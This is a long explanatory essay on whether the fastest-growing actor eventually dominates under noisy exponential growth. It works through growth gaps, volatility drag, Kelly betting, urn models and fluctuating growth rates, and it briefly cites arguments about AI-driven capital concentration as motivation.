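# Whether the fastest-growing actor comes to dominate when exponential growth is noisy

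## Exponential growth, shares and chance

A quantity grows exponentially when its increase over a short period is proportional to its size. Money at compound interest and bacteria with plenty of food grow this way, as do some firms, economies and populations for a time. If several such quantities grow at different constant rates, the one with the highest rate eventually makes up almost the whole total, however small it was at the start. *The law of proportionate growth and its siblings* (Schweitzer, 2019) traces the use of this growth law in economics to Robert Gibrat, who proposed it in 1931 for the growth of firms. Gibrat's growth rates were random, which makes it uncertain whether the fastest-growing quantity will come to dominate.

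An actor here is anything whose resources grow in proportion to what it already has, such as a firm, a state, an investor or a lineage of cells. Its share is its resources divided by the total resources of all actors.

Recent writing on AI has taken up the claim that the fastest grower takes nearly everything. One argument on an AI forum is that once AI agents manage all invested money, whichever agent compounds fastest will absorb the rest, because a company of copyable agents never becomes too large to run well. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, the economist Trammell and the podcaster Patel (2025) argue more carefully that after full automation, nearly everything will belong to those who start out richest, save most and invest for long-run returns. In *Dos Capital*, the blogger Zvi lists the assumptions behind this argument, including that governments redistribute little, that property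 claims hold at unlimited scale and that humans remain the main owners of capital. Even if all of these assumptions held, luck would complicate the forecast.

### Log size and the growth gap

An actor that grows at a continuous rate *g* has size *x*(*t*) = *x*(0)e^(*gt*) after *t* years. The natural logarithm of that is log *x*(0) + *gt*, so on a logarithmic scale the actor's path is a straight line whose slope is the growth rate. For two actors, A and B, subtracting one line from the other gives

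log(A/B) at time *t* = log(A/B) at the start + Δ*t*,

where Δ, the growth gap, is A's growth rate minus B's. The log ratio moves by Δ every year, and nothing else about the two actors matters. *Spatial competition constrains resistance to targeted cancer therapy* writes out the same derivation for two competing lines of cells, on the condition that both grow exponentially and do not interact.

Suppose A starts 100 times smaller than B and grows at 3 per cent a year against B's 2 per cent. The natural logarithm of 100 is about 4.6, and the gap on the log scale narrows by about 0.01 a year, so A needs about 460 years to draw level. To hold 90 per cent of the total, A must be nine times as large as B. The logarithm of 9 is about 2.2, which adds another 220 years. A's share follows an S-shaped (logistic) curve that rises slowly at first, from 1 per cent at the start to 9 per cent after 230 years,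 when A is halfway to drawing level on the log scale.

The times below come from the same arithmetic, for an actor that starts 100 times smaller than its only rival.

| Growth gap (percentage points a year) | Years until level | Years until 90 per cent | Years until 99 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 460 | 680 | 920 |
| 5 | 92 | 136 | 184 |
| 20 | 23 | 34 | 46 |
| 100 | 4.6 | 6.8 | 9.2 |

A larger head start delays A relatively little. With a gap of one point, starting 1,000 times smaller instead of 100 would add only 230 years to the 680. Halving the gap doubles every figure in the row.

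How quickly the faster grower takes over depends on the difference between the two growth rates, not their ratio. Takeover is as fast with rates of 3 and 2 per cent as with rates of 21 and 20 per cent, although the ratio is 1.5 in the first case and 1.05 in the second. *On measuring selection in experimental evolution* (Chevin, 2010) found that many biologists had mistakenly reported the ratio, stating how many times faster a mutant grew than the ordinary strain. In six of the nine articles Chevin reviewed, readers could not work out the difference from the published figures. Similarly, knowing that one firm grows "twice as fast" as another is not enough to work out how soon it will displace the other.

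If actors grow at the same rate, their relative sizes never change. The blog Astral Codex Ten describes an argument that AI will preserve today's inequalities of wealth in this way, because everyone will have about equally good AI advisers and so earn the same return. Trammell and Patel also expect people with the same budget to get much the same advice, but they do not expect equal growth, because some people reinvest more of what they earn. Suppose two equal fortunes both earn 10 per cent a year, and one owner reinvests nine points of it and the other seven. Their growth rates then differ by two points, and the thriftier owner holds 90 per cent of their joint wealth after about 110 years.

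With more than two actors, one that is not the fastest can gain share for years before losing it. In Schweitzer's selection equation, which covers any number of actors, an actor's share grows at the actor's own rate minus the average rate, weighted by share. That average rises as the faster actors come to make up more of the total. Schweitzer's illustration uses five growth rates of 10, 12.5, 15, 17.5 and 20 per cent per period. If all five actors start equal, the second-fastest actor's share climbs from 20 to 26 per cent over the first 23 periods. By then the average has reached 17.5 per cent, and the actor's share falls from there towards zero.

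### Where the arithmetic stops working

Schweitzer writes that in the end only one agent "survives". But if all the actors can keep expanding, only the loser's share shrinks towards zero, and the loser itself survives. In the two-actor example, B is 10,000 times its original size on the day A draws level. Where space or food is fixed, the loser can die out. *Exponential growth for self-reproduction in a catalytic reaction network* (2017) describes this happening to the slower of two populations in a flow reactor, a vessel with a steady inflow and outflow.

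That ten-thousandfold increase is also a reason for doubt. Schweitzer regards exponential growth as realistic only over intermediate periods, and his examples are modest, such as the number of developers on the software platform Sourceforge. Over longer periods growth meets limits, and their effect on the growth gap depends on how the actors' limits compare. Chevin describes a case where two strains grow at slightly different rates towards the same maximum population. The faster strain gains while there is room, but its advantage shrinks to nothing as the population nears the maximum, and the slower strain survives. If the faster strain also has a suitably higher maximum, its advantage persists and the S-curve continues to completion.

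The shape of growth matters as much as its limits. *Exponential growth for self-reproduction in a catalytic reaction network* follows Eigen and Schuster, two theorists of molecular evolution, in holding that the fittest type displaces its rivals only when growth is exponential. *The monetary growth order* (2012) sorts the possibilities by an exponent *p*, with growth proportional to size raised to the power *p*:

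- With *p* below 1, growth slows relative to size. Competitors settle into stable proportions that do not depend on where they began, and the more efficient one gets the larger part without pushing the other out.
- With *p* equal to 1, growth is exponential and the higher rate wins from any starting point.
- With *p* equal to 2, growth is hyperbolic: size would reach infinity at a finite date, and the outcome depends on who was larger at the start.

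Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) relies on hyperbolic growth to argue that a leading economy could pull away from others on the same growth path. A few years of data will seldom show whether an actor's *p* is above or below 1, but the long-run forecasts for the two cases differ greatly.

### What counts as dominating

An actor can be the largest without holding any particular share of the total. Among fifty actors of nearly equal size, a little over 2 per cent is enough. An actor with a majority is larger than all the others combined. Dominance means holding a still larger share, 90 per cent unless another figure is given. Dominance is permanent if the actor, having reached that share, never falls below it again.

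With two actors and no noise, the fastest-growing actor takes the lead and gains a majority at the same time, and keeps both. In the five-actor example with Schweitzer's rates, it leads from the start but gains a majority only after about 26 periods and a 90 per cent share only after about 92. At period 30, it therefore "dominates" if the word means holding a majority, but not if it means holding 90 per cent, which takes about sixty more periods.

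Chance also separates the last two meanings. An actor may hold 90 per cent today, fall back after a run of bad years and recover later. Trammell and Patel state their result as a probability. They suppose that everyone saves at the same rate and can buy the same investments, and that some people invest roughly so as to maximise the expected logarithm of their wealth (the Kelly rule). Then, for any fraction below 1, the probability that these people together own at least that fraction of the world tends to 1 as the time horizon grows without limit. The result applies to a group, which may have many members, and gives no date. A probability close to 1 at each late date also does not by itself guarantee that the group's share stays at or above that fraction throughout.

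### Which actor is the fastest

In ordinary speech, the fastest-growing firm is the one that grew most last year, but that figure is the least informative as well as the easiest to obtain. Carnegie Mellon University's *Models of self-organizing inequality* (2022), a set of lecture notes, simulates people whose incomes are each multiplied every year by a random factor drawn from the same range, 0.9 to 1.15. One person starts on 60,000 dollars and many others on 20,000. Over 20 years, 2.8 per cent of the poorer starters overtake the richer one. Their incomes grew much faster than the others' only by chance, so their past growth doesn't help to predict the next 20 years. If one person had a real advantage of one percentage point a year, that person's income would still grow more slowly than an otherwise identical rival's in about 46 years out of 100.

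Two other meanings of "growth rate" describe the odds an actor faces rather than its recorded growth. The expected growth rate, μ, is the growth rate of average size over all possible outcomes. The typical growth rate, *g*, is the rate at which the logarithm of size grows over a long time. The two are equal without noise, but with proportional shocks *g* = μ − σ²/2, where σ, the volatility, is the standard deviation of yearly changes in log size.

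The average and typical outcomes of noisy growth can differ enormously. Suppose an actor's size either doubles or halves each year, with equal chances. Because the average of 2 and ½ is 1.25, its average size across all possible outcomes grows by 25 per cent a year and after a century is nearly five billion times the starting size. But a doubling and a halving cancel, so the median size after a century is the starting size. A few very lucky outcomes account for nearly all of the average. A rival that grows by a steady 5 per cent a year has a lower expected growth rate but a higher typical one, and after a century it is more than 130 times its starting size. In the extreme case, which Schweitzer describes as counterintuitive, the average grows while every individual path shrinks towards zero. This happens whenever the arithmetic mean of the yearly growth factors is above 1 and their geometric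 mean is below 1.

Biologists face the same problem in defining "fitness". Smith, Doulcier and colleagues (2026), in *Why there are so many definitions of fitness in models*, show that the choice of definition can change which traits a model implies will evolve. One of their examples is an annual plant in a place with occasional droughts. A plant whose seeds all sprout at once multiplies fastest in every good year and may also have the highest expected growth rate if droughts are rare, but the first drought kills its entire line. A plant that keeps some of its seeds dormant multiplies more slowly in good years, but its line survives the drought. In such cases, Smith and colleagues use the geometric mean, which corresponds to the typical growth rate.

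So "the fastest-growing actor will dominate" can mean at least three things. It is clearly unreliable if "fastest-growing" refers to last year's growth. If it refers to expected growth, the fastest-growing actor can be one that will almost certainly dwindle. The version worth testing is about the actor with the highest typical growth rate, so Δ means the difference between two actors' typical growth rates.

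### Three kinds of randomness

A proportional shock is a one-off random gain or loss that scales with the actor's size and leaves its growth rate unchanged, as when a bad year costs an investor a tenth of the portfolio. Small-number luck is randomness that matters while an actor is small and averages out as it grows. For example, Smith and colleagues describe how a beneficial mutation can die out by chance while only a few individuals carry it. A growth-rate shock is a random change in the growth rate. It may fade, like the effect of a fashionable product, or last, like the effect of losing a key patent.

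Whether the fastest-growing actor comes to dominate depends on the kind of noise. On a logarithmic scale, a proportional shock shifts an actor's line up or down without changing its slope. Bad luck while an actor is still small can end its line before its growth rate has had time to matter. A growth-rate shock changes the slope. Under proportional shocks, one actor still has the highest underlying growth rate, even if decades of data cannot reveal which one. If growth rates change permanently, the actor that is fastest now may not be fastest in fifty years, so a forecast that "the fastest" will win no longer identifies a particular actor.

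## Models with fixed growth rates and random shocks

Geometric Brownian motion is the standard model of exponential growth with proportional shocks. Each actor has a fixed expected growth rate μ and a fixed volatility σ, and at every moment it gains or loses a small random amount in proportion to its size. In the basic version, each actor's shocks are independent of other actors' shocks and of its own past, and nothing flows between actors. Peters and Adamou (2018), in *The sum of log-normal variates in geometric Brownian motion*, explain that this simple model is useful because any quantity whose proportional changes are independent and random, with a finite mean and variance, behaves like it after a long enough time. Many small shocks add up on the log scale, and their sum approaches a bell curve whatever the distribution of the individual shocks. The results below therefore depend little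 on the shape of the shocks, but they require μ and σ to stay constant.

### Why volatility lowers the typical growth rate

An investor who gains 40 per cent one year and loses 40 per cent the next has 84 per cent of the original sum left. The two percentages average zero, but the loss applies to a larger sum than the gain did. The formula *g* = μ − σ²/2 accounts for this effect by subtracting half the variance, σ²/2, from the average growth rate, μ.

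The model's equation is d*x* = *x*(μ d*t* + σ d*W*). Over a short step of time d*t*, the actor's size changes by a fraction *u*, which is μ d*t* plus a random shock with mean zero and standard deviation σ√d*t*. The typical growth rate then follows in four steps:

1. The size goes from *x* to *x*(1 + *u*), so its logarithm rises by log(1 + *u*).
2. For small *u*, log(1 + *u*) is very nearly *u* − *u*²/2.
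3. The average of *u* is μ d*t*, because the shock averages zero. The average of *u*² is σ² d*t*, because a shock's square is never negative and so does not cancel out. The remaining terms are too small to matter.
4. The logarithm therefore rises on average by (μ − σ²/2) d*t*.

Adding up the steps over *t* years gives

log *x*(*t*) = log *x*(0) + (μ − σ²/2)*t* + σ*W*(*t*),

where *W*(*t*), the sum of all the shocks so far, follows a bell curve with mean zero and variance *t*. With σ at 40 per cent, the cost σ²/2 is 8 percentage points a year. The investor above lost 8.7 points a year on the log scale, slightly more because yearly jumps of 40 per cent are not small steps.

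Over time, fewer and fewer actors keep up with the average. Peters and Klein (2012), in *Ergodicity breaking in geometric Brownian motion*, simulated 10,000 paths with an expected growth rate of 5 per cent and a volatility of about 45 per cent, which gives a typical growth rate of −5 per cent. With these figures, fewer than one path in twenty lies above the average after about 54 years.

Peters and Klein also derive how far an actor's measured growth rate strays from its typical rate, *g*. Measured over *t* years, the growth rate follows a bell curve around *g* with a standard deviation of σ/√*t*. If volatility is 10 per cent, that standard deviation is about 3 percentage points for ten years of data and 1 percentage point for a century.

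### The highest typical growth rate wins in the end

For two actors, A and B, proportional shocks add a noise term to the formula for the log ratio:

log(A/B) at time *t* = log(A/B) at the start + Δ*t* + noise.

The noise is a sum of independent yearly shocks, with mean zero and variance *s*²*t*, where *s*² is the variance of the yearly change in the log ratio. By the law of large numbers, the noise divided by *t* tends to zero, so the log ratio divided by *t* tends to the growth gap Δ. If Δ is positive, the log ratio grows without limit and A's share tends to 1. With several slower rivals, the same argument applies to each, so all their shares tend to zero.

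The dominance is also permanent. With probability one, A's share eventually stays at or above 90 per cent forever, and later at or above 99 per cent. If two actors tie for the highest *g*, only their joint share tends to 1.

Expected growth affects this only through *g*. Suppose one actor has an expected growth rate of 12 per cent and a volatility of 40 per cent, and a second has 7 per cent and 10 per cent. Their typical growth rates are 4 and 6.5 per cent, so the second actor eventually holds nearly everything. After a century, the first actor's average size is about 160,000 times its starting size, and the second's is about 1,100 times. Their median sizes are about 55 and 665 times their starting sizes. The first actor has about a 2 per cent chance of reaching its average size.

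If the two actors start equal, however, the one with the higher typical growth rate has only about a 73 per cent chance of being ahead after 100 years.

### The same result in betting and in biology

Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, imagined a gambler who receives the results of games over an unreliable wire in time to bet on them at even money. Each message is correct with probability *q*. Staking everything on each message maximises the gambler's expected capital, but one wrong message wipes it out. With *q* at 60 per cent, expected capital after ten bets is about six times the original stake, but the chance of having any money left is 0.6 per cent.

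If the gambler instead stakes a fixed fraction *f* each time, capital grows per bet at the rate

*G* = *q* log(1 + *f*) + *p* log(1 − *f*).

The rate is highest, at about 2 per cent per bet, when *f* equals *q* − *p*, here 20 per cent of capital. A gambler who stakes 40 per cent has an expected gain of 8 per cent per bet instead of 4, but a typical growth rate just below zero. Kelly concluded that the gambler with the highest *G* will, with probability one, "eventually get ahead and stay ahead" of a gambler who stakes any other fraction. He reasoned that logarithms add up over repeated bets, so the law of large numbers applies to them.

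Kelly noted that a gambler who can bet only one dollar a week, and cannot reinvest his winnings, should maximise expected gain because his money does not compound. Kelly's proof covers only gamblers who bet fixed fractions of their money.

Breiman's *Optimal Gambling Systems for Favorable Games* (1961) removed the second restriction by allowing strategies that change with the history of play. He proved that a gambler who maximises the expected logarithm of capital does at least as well in the long run as a rival using any other strategy. The ratio of the rival's fortune to this gambler's converges to a finite limit, whose expected value is at most 1 if they start with equal fortunes. If the rival's shortfalls in expected log growth add up without bound, the limit is zero. A rival who imitates the best strategy ever more closely can therefore avoid being left behind. Breiman also showed that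 the best strategy minimises the average time to reach a distant target sum, to within an amount that stays bounded however distant the target.

*Optimal strategies for repeated games* extends the result to a wider class of bets and adds that the expected value of the ratio never exceeds 1. A rival who starts with equal wealth therefore has at most a one-in-ten chance of ever being ten times as rich. This limit holds only because both gamblers can bet on the same events. A firm cannot buy a stake in every rival, and if two firms have independent shocks and the same typical growth rate, each is certain to be ten times the other's size at some point, given unlimited time.

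Biologists reached the same conclusion about populations. *On Population Growth in a Randomly Varying Environment* (Lewontin and Cohen, 1969) points out that expected population size can grow without limit while extinction becomes nearly certain. *The Two Faces of Fitness* (Sober, 2001) reports one of their examples, in which a population has a 90 per cent chance each year of growing by 10 per cent and a 10 per cent chance of shrinking by 70 per cent. The arithmetic mean of the yearly factors is 1.02, so expected size grows by 2 per cent a year. Their geometric mean is about 0.97, so the typical population shrinks by more than 3 per cent a year. After a century, expected size has grown sevenfold, while the median population is at 3 per cent of its starting size and about one population in five is larger than when it began.

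In Lewontin and Cohen's model, "extinction" means only that the population tends towards zero. It is still positive at every finite date, as Keiding (1974) notes in *Extinction and Exponential Growth in Random Environments*. A line can die out at a definite time only if the model also includes chance in individual births and deaths, which matters when numbers are small. With or without this addition, eventual decline requires the expected logarithm of the yearly growth factor to be negative.

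In Sober's example, type A organisms always have two offspring. Type B organisms all have one in a bad generation and all have three in a good one. Good and bad generations are equally likely, so both types average two offspring, but if they start with equal shares, A's expected share after one generation is about 53 per cent. Over many generations, A's share tends to 1, because A doubles each generation while B typically multiplies by 1.73, the square root of 3.

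### How long it takes to lead

From an equal start, A leads at time *t* if the log ratio is above zero. The log ratio follows a bell curve with mean Δ*t* and standard deviation *s*√*t*, so the chance that A leads is

Φ(Δ√*t*/*s*),

where Φ(*z*) is the probability that a bell-curve variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below *z*. Φ reaches 95 per cent at *z* = 1.645. Setting Δ√*t*/*s* equal to 1.645 and squaring gives

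*t* = 2.7 *s*²/Δ².

If the actors' shocks are independent, *s*² is the sum of their two squared volatilities. With a growth gap of 1 percentage point and a volatility of 10 per cent each, *s*² is 0.02 and Δ² is 0.0001, so the wait is about 540 years. With the same gap and a volatility of 3 per cent each, it is about 49 years. Young firms can have much larger gaps and volatilities. With a gap of 50 points (Δ = 0.5) and a volatility of 50 per cent each, the wait is about 5.4 years.

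The slower actor may be behind at a given date and still take the lead later. The chance that it leads at that date or any later one is exactly twice the chance that it leads at that date. Being 95 per cent certain that A has taken the lead permanently therefore requires a multiplier of 3.8 rather than 2.7. Holding 90 per cent of the total takes longer still, because the log ratio must exceed 2.2 rather than zero.

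| Growth gap; volatility of each actor | Years until A leads | Years until A leads for good | Years until A holds 90 per cent | Years to 90 per cent without noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point; 10 per cent | 540 | 770 | 930 | 220 |
| 1 point; 3 per cent | 49 | 69 | 350 | 220 |
| 50 points; 50 per cent | 5.4 | 7.7 | 13 | 4.4 |

*Two actors start equal and have independent shocks. The first three columns of years give the date at which the chance reaches 95 per cent.*

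Halving the growth gap quadruples the time the faster actor needs to be reliably ahead, rather than doubling it as it would without noise, because the time varies with the inverse square of the gap. With a gap of half a percentage point and 10 per cent volatility, it takes more than 2,000 years. A head start for the slower actor adds to the delay. If A begins 100 times smaller than B but grows one percentage point faster, it draws level after 460 years without noise. At 10 per cent volatility, A has only an even chance of being ahead at that point, and 95 per cent certainty takes about 1,300 years.

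The formula also gives the length of record needed to identify the faster-growing actor. If two actors start equal, the one that is ahead has the higher measured growth rate. So if their true growth rates differ by one percentage point and volatility is 10 per cent, someone judging from past data alone would need 540 years of it to pick the faster grower correctly 95 times in 100. With ten years of data, they would be right 59 times in 100.

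### Shocks that all actors share

Some shocks hit many actors at once, such as recessions for firms in the same economy or crashes for investors in the same market. A shock that multiplies every actor's size by the same factor leaves all shares unchanged, because the factor cancels out of the numerator and denominator. On the log scale, it moves both lines by the same amount, so the gap between them stays the same.

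In general, *s*² = σ_A² + σ_B² − 2ρσ_Aσ_B, where ρ is the correlation between the two actors' shocks. In the first case in the table, where each actor has a volatility of 10 per cent, a correlation of 0.5 reduces the time to lead from 540 years to 270, and a correlation of 0.9 reduces it to 54. An actor's own volatility can therefore badly overstate how uncertain the contest is. The relevant figure is the volatility of its growth relative to its rivals', which historical studies report less often.

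Common shocks cancel out completely only if the actors are equally exposed to them. Suppose two investors hold the same fund, but one borrows to double the stake. A crash then hits the borrower twice as hard, which changes the investors' shares of their combined wealth. Volatility also lowers the borrower's growth rate by four times as much. If the fund's volatility is 10 per cent, this reduction, σ²/2, is half a percentage point a year for the investor who doesn't borrow and 2 points for the one who does. Common shocks can therefore change the growth gap as well as add noise to it.

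### Actors with equal growth rates

If two actors have the same typical growth rate, Δ is zero and the log ratio is a random walk without drift, so nothing pulls it back towards zero. Its standard deviation, *s*√*t*, grows without limit, and the actors become less and less likely to be of similar size. With a volatility of 10 per cent each and independent shocks, the chance that one of the two holds more than 90 per cent of their combined total is 12 per cent after a century, 62 per cent after 1,000 years and 88 per cent after 10,000.

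But the dominance is never permanent, because a random walk without drift keeps returning to zero. The relative size of two equal actors keeps wandering between large and small values, as does the size of a population whose typical growth is exactly zero. Keiding made this point about populations to correct another author's claim that such a population has an even chance of growing to infinity or shrinking to nothing.

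Lead changes are nonetheless rarer than one might expect. If the two actors start level, then however long the period, there is about a 41 per cent chance that one of them leads for more than nine-tenths of it, and an even chance that the lead does not change hands in the second half. After 1,000 years, an actor with no advantage might therefore hold 95 per cent of the total and have led for five centuries.

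Averaging over a long history does not reveal the mistake either. *A recipe for irreproducible results* (2017) shows that the running average of a random walk of this kind never converges. Its mean across many repetitions is zero, but in any single history it strays further from zero as time passes. In the example above, the log ratio averaged over the first 1,000 years has a standard deviation of about 2.6, equivalent to one actor being about 13 times the size of the other. The measured growth gap does converge to its true value of zero, but slowly, with a typical error of *s*/√*t*.

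In *Winner take all*, the physicist Ole Peters uses the same mathematics to dispute the belief that competition automatically stabilises the relative sizes of companies because large ones grow complacent and smaller ones overtake them. He proposes testing this belief by asking whether the distribution of relative sizes settles down in the long run and, if so, how quickly. The speed matters because an economy that takes a century to settle down gives little comfort to the people living in it. Under geometric Brownian motion, the distribution never settles down, because relative sizes keep spreading apart.

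Peters writes that the largest company's share tends to 1 and that this company ends up with essentially everything. If the companies have equal growth rates, this is true only in the sense that the largest share is very probably close to 1 at any sufficiently late date. But the lead never stops changing hands, so the model predicts a long series of temporary monopolies, and the largest share must fall to a half or less each time one company overtakes another.

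Gabaix (2009), in *Power Laws in Economics and Finance*, credits Gibrat with observing that purely proportional random growth does not lead to a stable distribution of sizes, because the variance of log size increases without bound. Adding a friction, such as a floor that stops small firms from shrinking further, or transfers between actors can produce a stable distribution. Whether relative sizes stabilize in a real economy therefore depends on how strong such forces are.

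### Many actors

With a large number of equal actors, chance takes longer to concentrate the total in a few hands, because every actor's fortune starts as a small part of the whole. Peters and Adamou find that for *N* actors the change comes at a time of about

*t* = 2 ln *N*/σ²,

where ln is the natural logarithm. Before then, the total is spread over many actors. Afterwards, a few of them hold a substantial fraction, however large *N* is.

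The formula comes from comparing the luckiest actor with the paths that contribute most to the average. At time *t*, those paths are lucky enough to have a log size about σ²*t* above the typical one, while the luckiest of *N* actors is about σ√(2*t* ln *N*) above it. At first the actor's lead is the larger of the two, so some actors are on the paths that contribute most. But the lead of those paths grows in proportion to *t* and the luckiest actor's only in proportion to √*t*, so the paths eventually move out of reach. From then on, the few largest actors make up most of the total.

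Peters and Adamou also sketch a cruder calculation, which estimates when the total becomes unpredictable from one sample of actors to the next. The resulting time is ln *N*/σ², half as long. *Ergodicity breaking in wealth dynamics* (2021) uses this shorter figure. In both calculations, volatility matters much more than the number of actors. With a volatility of 10 per cent, the longer formula gives about 920 years for 100 actors and only twice that for 10,000. With a volatility of 50 per cent, it gives about 37 years for 100 actors.

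This kind of concentration is still far from dominance. For large *N*, the largest actor is typically about twice the size of the second-largest at the time the formula gives, and about four times its size after four times as long. In the example with 10 per cent volatility, a fourfold lead typically takes nearly 3,700 years.

Concentration also slows the growth of the total. Peters and Adamou show that the total's average growth rate on the log scale is exactly μ minus σ²/2 times the expected sum of the squared shares. With many equal actors, that sum is close to zero and the total grows at about μ. When one actor holds nearly everything, the sum is close to 1 and the total grows at only about μ − σ²/2, the same rate as any single actor. In their simulations of 256 actors, with the same parameters as Peters and Klein used, the total at first grows by 5 per cent a year but in the long run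 shrinks by 5 per cent a year.

An actor with the highest *g* can therefore lose ground at first to a crowd of slower ones. Suppose the steady actor from earlier, with an expected growth rate of 7 per cent and a typical rate of 6.5, faces 100 volatile actors, each with an expected rate of 12 per cent and a typical rate of 4. The steady actor takes nearly everything in the end because it has the highest *g*, but the crowd's total at first grows at close to 12 per cent, so the steady actor's share shrinks. On average, it loses ground on the log scale until the sum of squared shares within the crowd reaches about 0.69, which means that one volatile actor holds roughly 80 per cent of the crowd's wealth. It takes about 1,600 years for the steady actor to have an even chance of being larger than the luckiest of the hundred.

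Having many rivals delays the fastest-growing actor's rise to the lead, even when all are equally volatile, because one of the rivals will be lucky. In Peters and Adamou's approximation, luck adds about σ√(2 ln *N*/*t*) to the yearly growth rate of the luckiest of *N* actors. For 100 actors with a volatility of 10 per cent, that is about 3 percentage points a year over the first century (an exact calculation gives 2.5). An actor whose underlying growth rate is one point higher than its rivals' will therefore usually trail at least one of them for a long time. If all start equal, it needs about 540 years for a 95 per cent chance of leading a single rival, 1,200 years for nine, 1,900 years for 99 and 2,500 years for 999. Each tenfold increase in the number of actors adds about 600 to 700 years.

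These delays are finite because luck adds less to the luckiest rival's growth rate as time passes. Peters and Klein prove that, for any fixed number of actors, the chance that at least one of them beats its typical growth rate by a given margin tends to zero over time. They also show that this chance tends to 1 if the date is fixed and the number of actors grows without limit. So in a large enough field, some slower actor is almost certain to be ahead of the fastest at any date chosen in advance.

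The calculations so far assume that one actor grows faster than otherwise identical rivals. Kemp and Bettencourt (2022), in *Statistical Dynamics of Wealth Inequality in Stochastic Models of Growth*, let growth rates vary across the whole population, with a standard deviation σ_G. If everyone starts equal, the variance of log size after *t* years is σ²*t* + σ_G²*t*². The first term comes from luck and the second from lasting differences in growth rates. The second term becomes the larger one after σ²/σ_G² years. This takes 100 years if volatility (σ) is 10 per cent and σ_G is about one percentage point, and 36 years with the 15 per cent volatility and 2.5-point spread that Kemp and Bettencourt use in one of their illustrations. Before then, luck explains more of the differences in size than growth rates do, and the largest actors are more likely to have been lucky than fast.

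## Models with early luck or changing growth rates

Chance events affect small actors most. A firm with three customers loses a third of them if one moves away, but losing one customer hardly affects a firm with three million. Bad luck early on delays the fastest-growing actor but rarely keeps it from dominating unless it dies out while small. Temporary shocks to growth rates also only cause a delay. If growth rates change permanently, today's fastest-growing actor may never dominate.

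### Luck while an actor is small

Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2014), in *Duration and Intensity of Cumulative Advantage Competitions*, analysed a contest between two actors for units of wealth that arrive one at a time. Each new unit goes to an actor with probability proportional to its fitness times its current wealth. If A's fitness is *r* times B's, A receives the next unit with probability

*r*A/(*r*A + B),

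where A and B stand for the actors' current wealth. Suppose *r* is 1.1 and each actor starts with one unit. A then has a 52 per cent chance of receiving the next one. If B gets it instead, A's chance of receiving the one after that falls to 35 per cent, so early luck feeds on itself.

The fitter actor still always takes a permanent lead eventually. To measure how long this takes, Jiang and colleagues counted the units added before the last tie. The chance that the last tie comes after *n* units falls roughly in proportion to a negative power of *n* (a power-law tail). The size of that power is close to (*r* − 1) times the fitter actor's starting wealth; the proven bounds are that figure and one slightly below it. In the example it is at most 0.1, so waiting for ten times as many units reduces the chance of another tie by only about a fifth.

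If the actors are equally fit, the power is ½ regardless of what they start with, so very long contests are rarer than when one actor has a slight advantage. An equally fit actor that falls far behind early usually stays behind, so the contest ends early. A slightly fitter actor that falls far behind must still overtake its rival, which can take a very long time. Jiang and colleagues call this the "struggle of the fittest". In one of their simulated contests with *r* at 1.1, the fitter actor took over only after 69,426 units. If wealth did not affect the odds, A would have a 52 per cent chance of receiving each unit, and the chance of any tie after the first 10,000 units would be less than one in 10,000.

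In these long contests, the less fit actor typically gets ahead early, leads unchallenged for a long time, and then loses the lead for good. The number of ties has a much thinner tail than the duration. With *r* at 2 and an equal start, the chance of more than ten ties is below 2 per cent.

### The same contest in years

Measuring these contests by the number of units added makes them look longer than they would be in years, because units arrive faster as the actors grow. *On the Duration and Intensity of Competitions in Nonlinear Pólya Urn Processes* (Jiang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2016) models the contest in continuous time. An actor with fitness *f* and *j* units waits a random time, averaging 1/(*fj*), for its next unit, whatever the other actor does. The two actors' units arrive in any given order with the same probability as in the original contest. *Asymptotic fluctuations in supercritical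 multi-type Crump-Mode-Jagers processes* (2026) describes an equivalent construction, in which each unit produces new units after its own random wait.

In calendar time, therefore, the model consists of two independent birth processes, each growing exponentially at a rate equal to its fitness. When the fitter actor overtook the other in the simulated contest, each had about 35,000 units. If B grows at 20 per cent a year and A at 22 per cent, growing from one unit to 35,000 takes roughly 50 years, and each further tenfold increase adds only 11 or 12 years. The original model fixes only the ratio of the two growth rates, so it gives no dates. At rates of 2 and 2.2 per cent, the actors would gain units in the same order, but the process would take ten times as long.

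The birth-process version also gives the chance that luck still outweighs growth at a given date. After the first few doublings, each actor's size is close to e^(*ft*) times a random multiplier that its earliest gains have fixed. If both start with a single unit, the chance that the slower actor is ahead after *t* years is approximately

1/(1 + e^(Δ*t*)).

With a growth gap of 2 percentage points, the slower actor has a 27 per cent chance of leading after 50 years, so the contest that lasted 69,426 units was not exceptional. With a gap of one point, the faster actor needs about 290 years for a 95 per cent chance of leading. Halving the gap doubles this wait, because early luck stops accumulating once the actors are large. Under proportional shocks, halving the gap quadruples the wait. A larger start also shortens it. If both actors start with 100 units and grow at about 20 per cent a year,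 the wait for the same one-point gap falls from 290 years to about 23.

When actors have equal fitness, early luck permanently fixes their shares. *First Passage Properties of the Polya Urn Process* (2010) notes that the share settles at a limit which differs from one run to the next. If two actors start with one unit each, every limit between 0 and 100 per cent is equally likely, so there is a 20 per cent chance that one of them permanently holds more than 90 per cent. Luck matters much less when the starting numbers are larger. If each actor starts with 100 units, the final share nearly always lies between 43 and 57 per cent. Proportional shocks, by contrast, never produce permanent dominance between equal actors.

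The guarantee that the fitter actor wins assumes that feedback is no stronger than proportional and that actors never lose units. If feedback is stronger, the less fit actor can win outright. To see the effect of losses, suppose each unit produces another at a rate of 30 per cent a year and disappears at a rate of 20 per cent. An actor that starts with one unit then has a two-in-three chance of dying out, even though its expected growth rate is 10 per cent a year. If it starts with ten units, the chance is below 2 per cent. Among very small actors, the one with the highest growth rate may therefore die out before it can dominate.

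### Growth-rate shocks that fade

*Fluctuating growth rates link turnover and unevenness in species-rich communities* (2025) models temporary changes in growth with an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck process, in which random shocks push the growth rate away from a fixed long-run average and a steady pull brings it back. Let *d* be the standard deviation of the growth rate, and τ the number of years a deviation takes to shrink to about 37 per cent of its original size.

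Over periods much longer than τ, these shocks act like proportional shocks with a yearly variance of

2*d*²τ.

The factor τ appears because when growth is above average one year, it will probably be above average the next year too, so the yearly deviations add up instead of cancelling. The factor 2 appears because each year's growth is correlated with both the years before it and the years after it.

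Year-to-year variation in growth understates the long-run noise whenever good and bad spells last. If growth deviates by 5 percentage points and τ is three years, the equivalent volatility is about 12 per cent, although growth in any single year varies by slightly less than 5 points. If two such actors start equal, with independent shocks and a gap of one point between their long-run averages, the faster one needs about 810 years to have a 95 per cent chance of leading. It would need 135 years if the shocks were 5 per cent a year and also independent from year to year.

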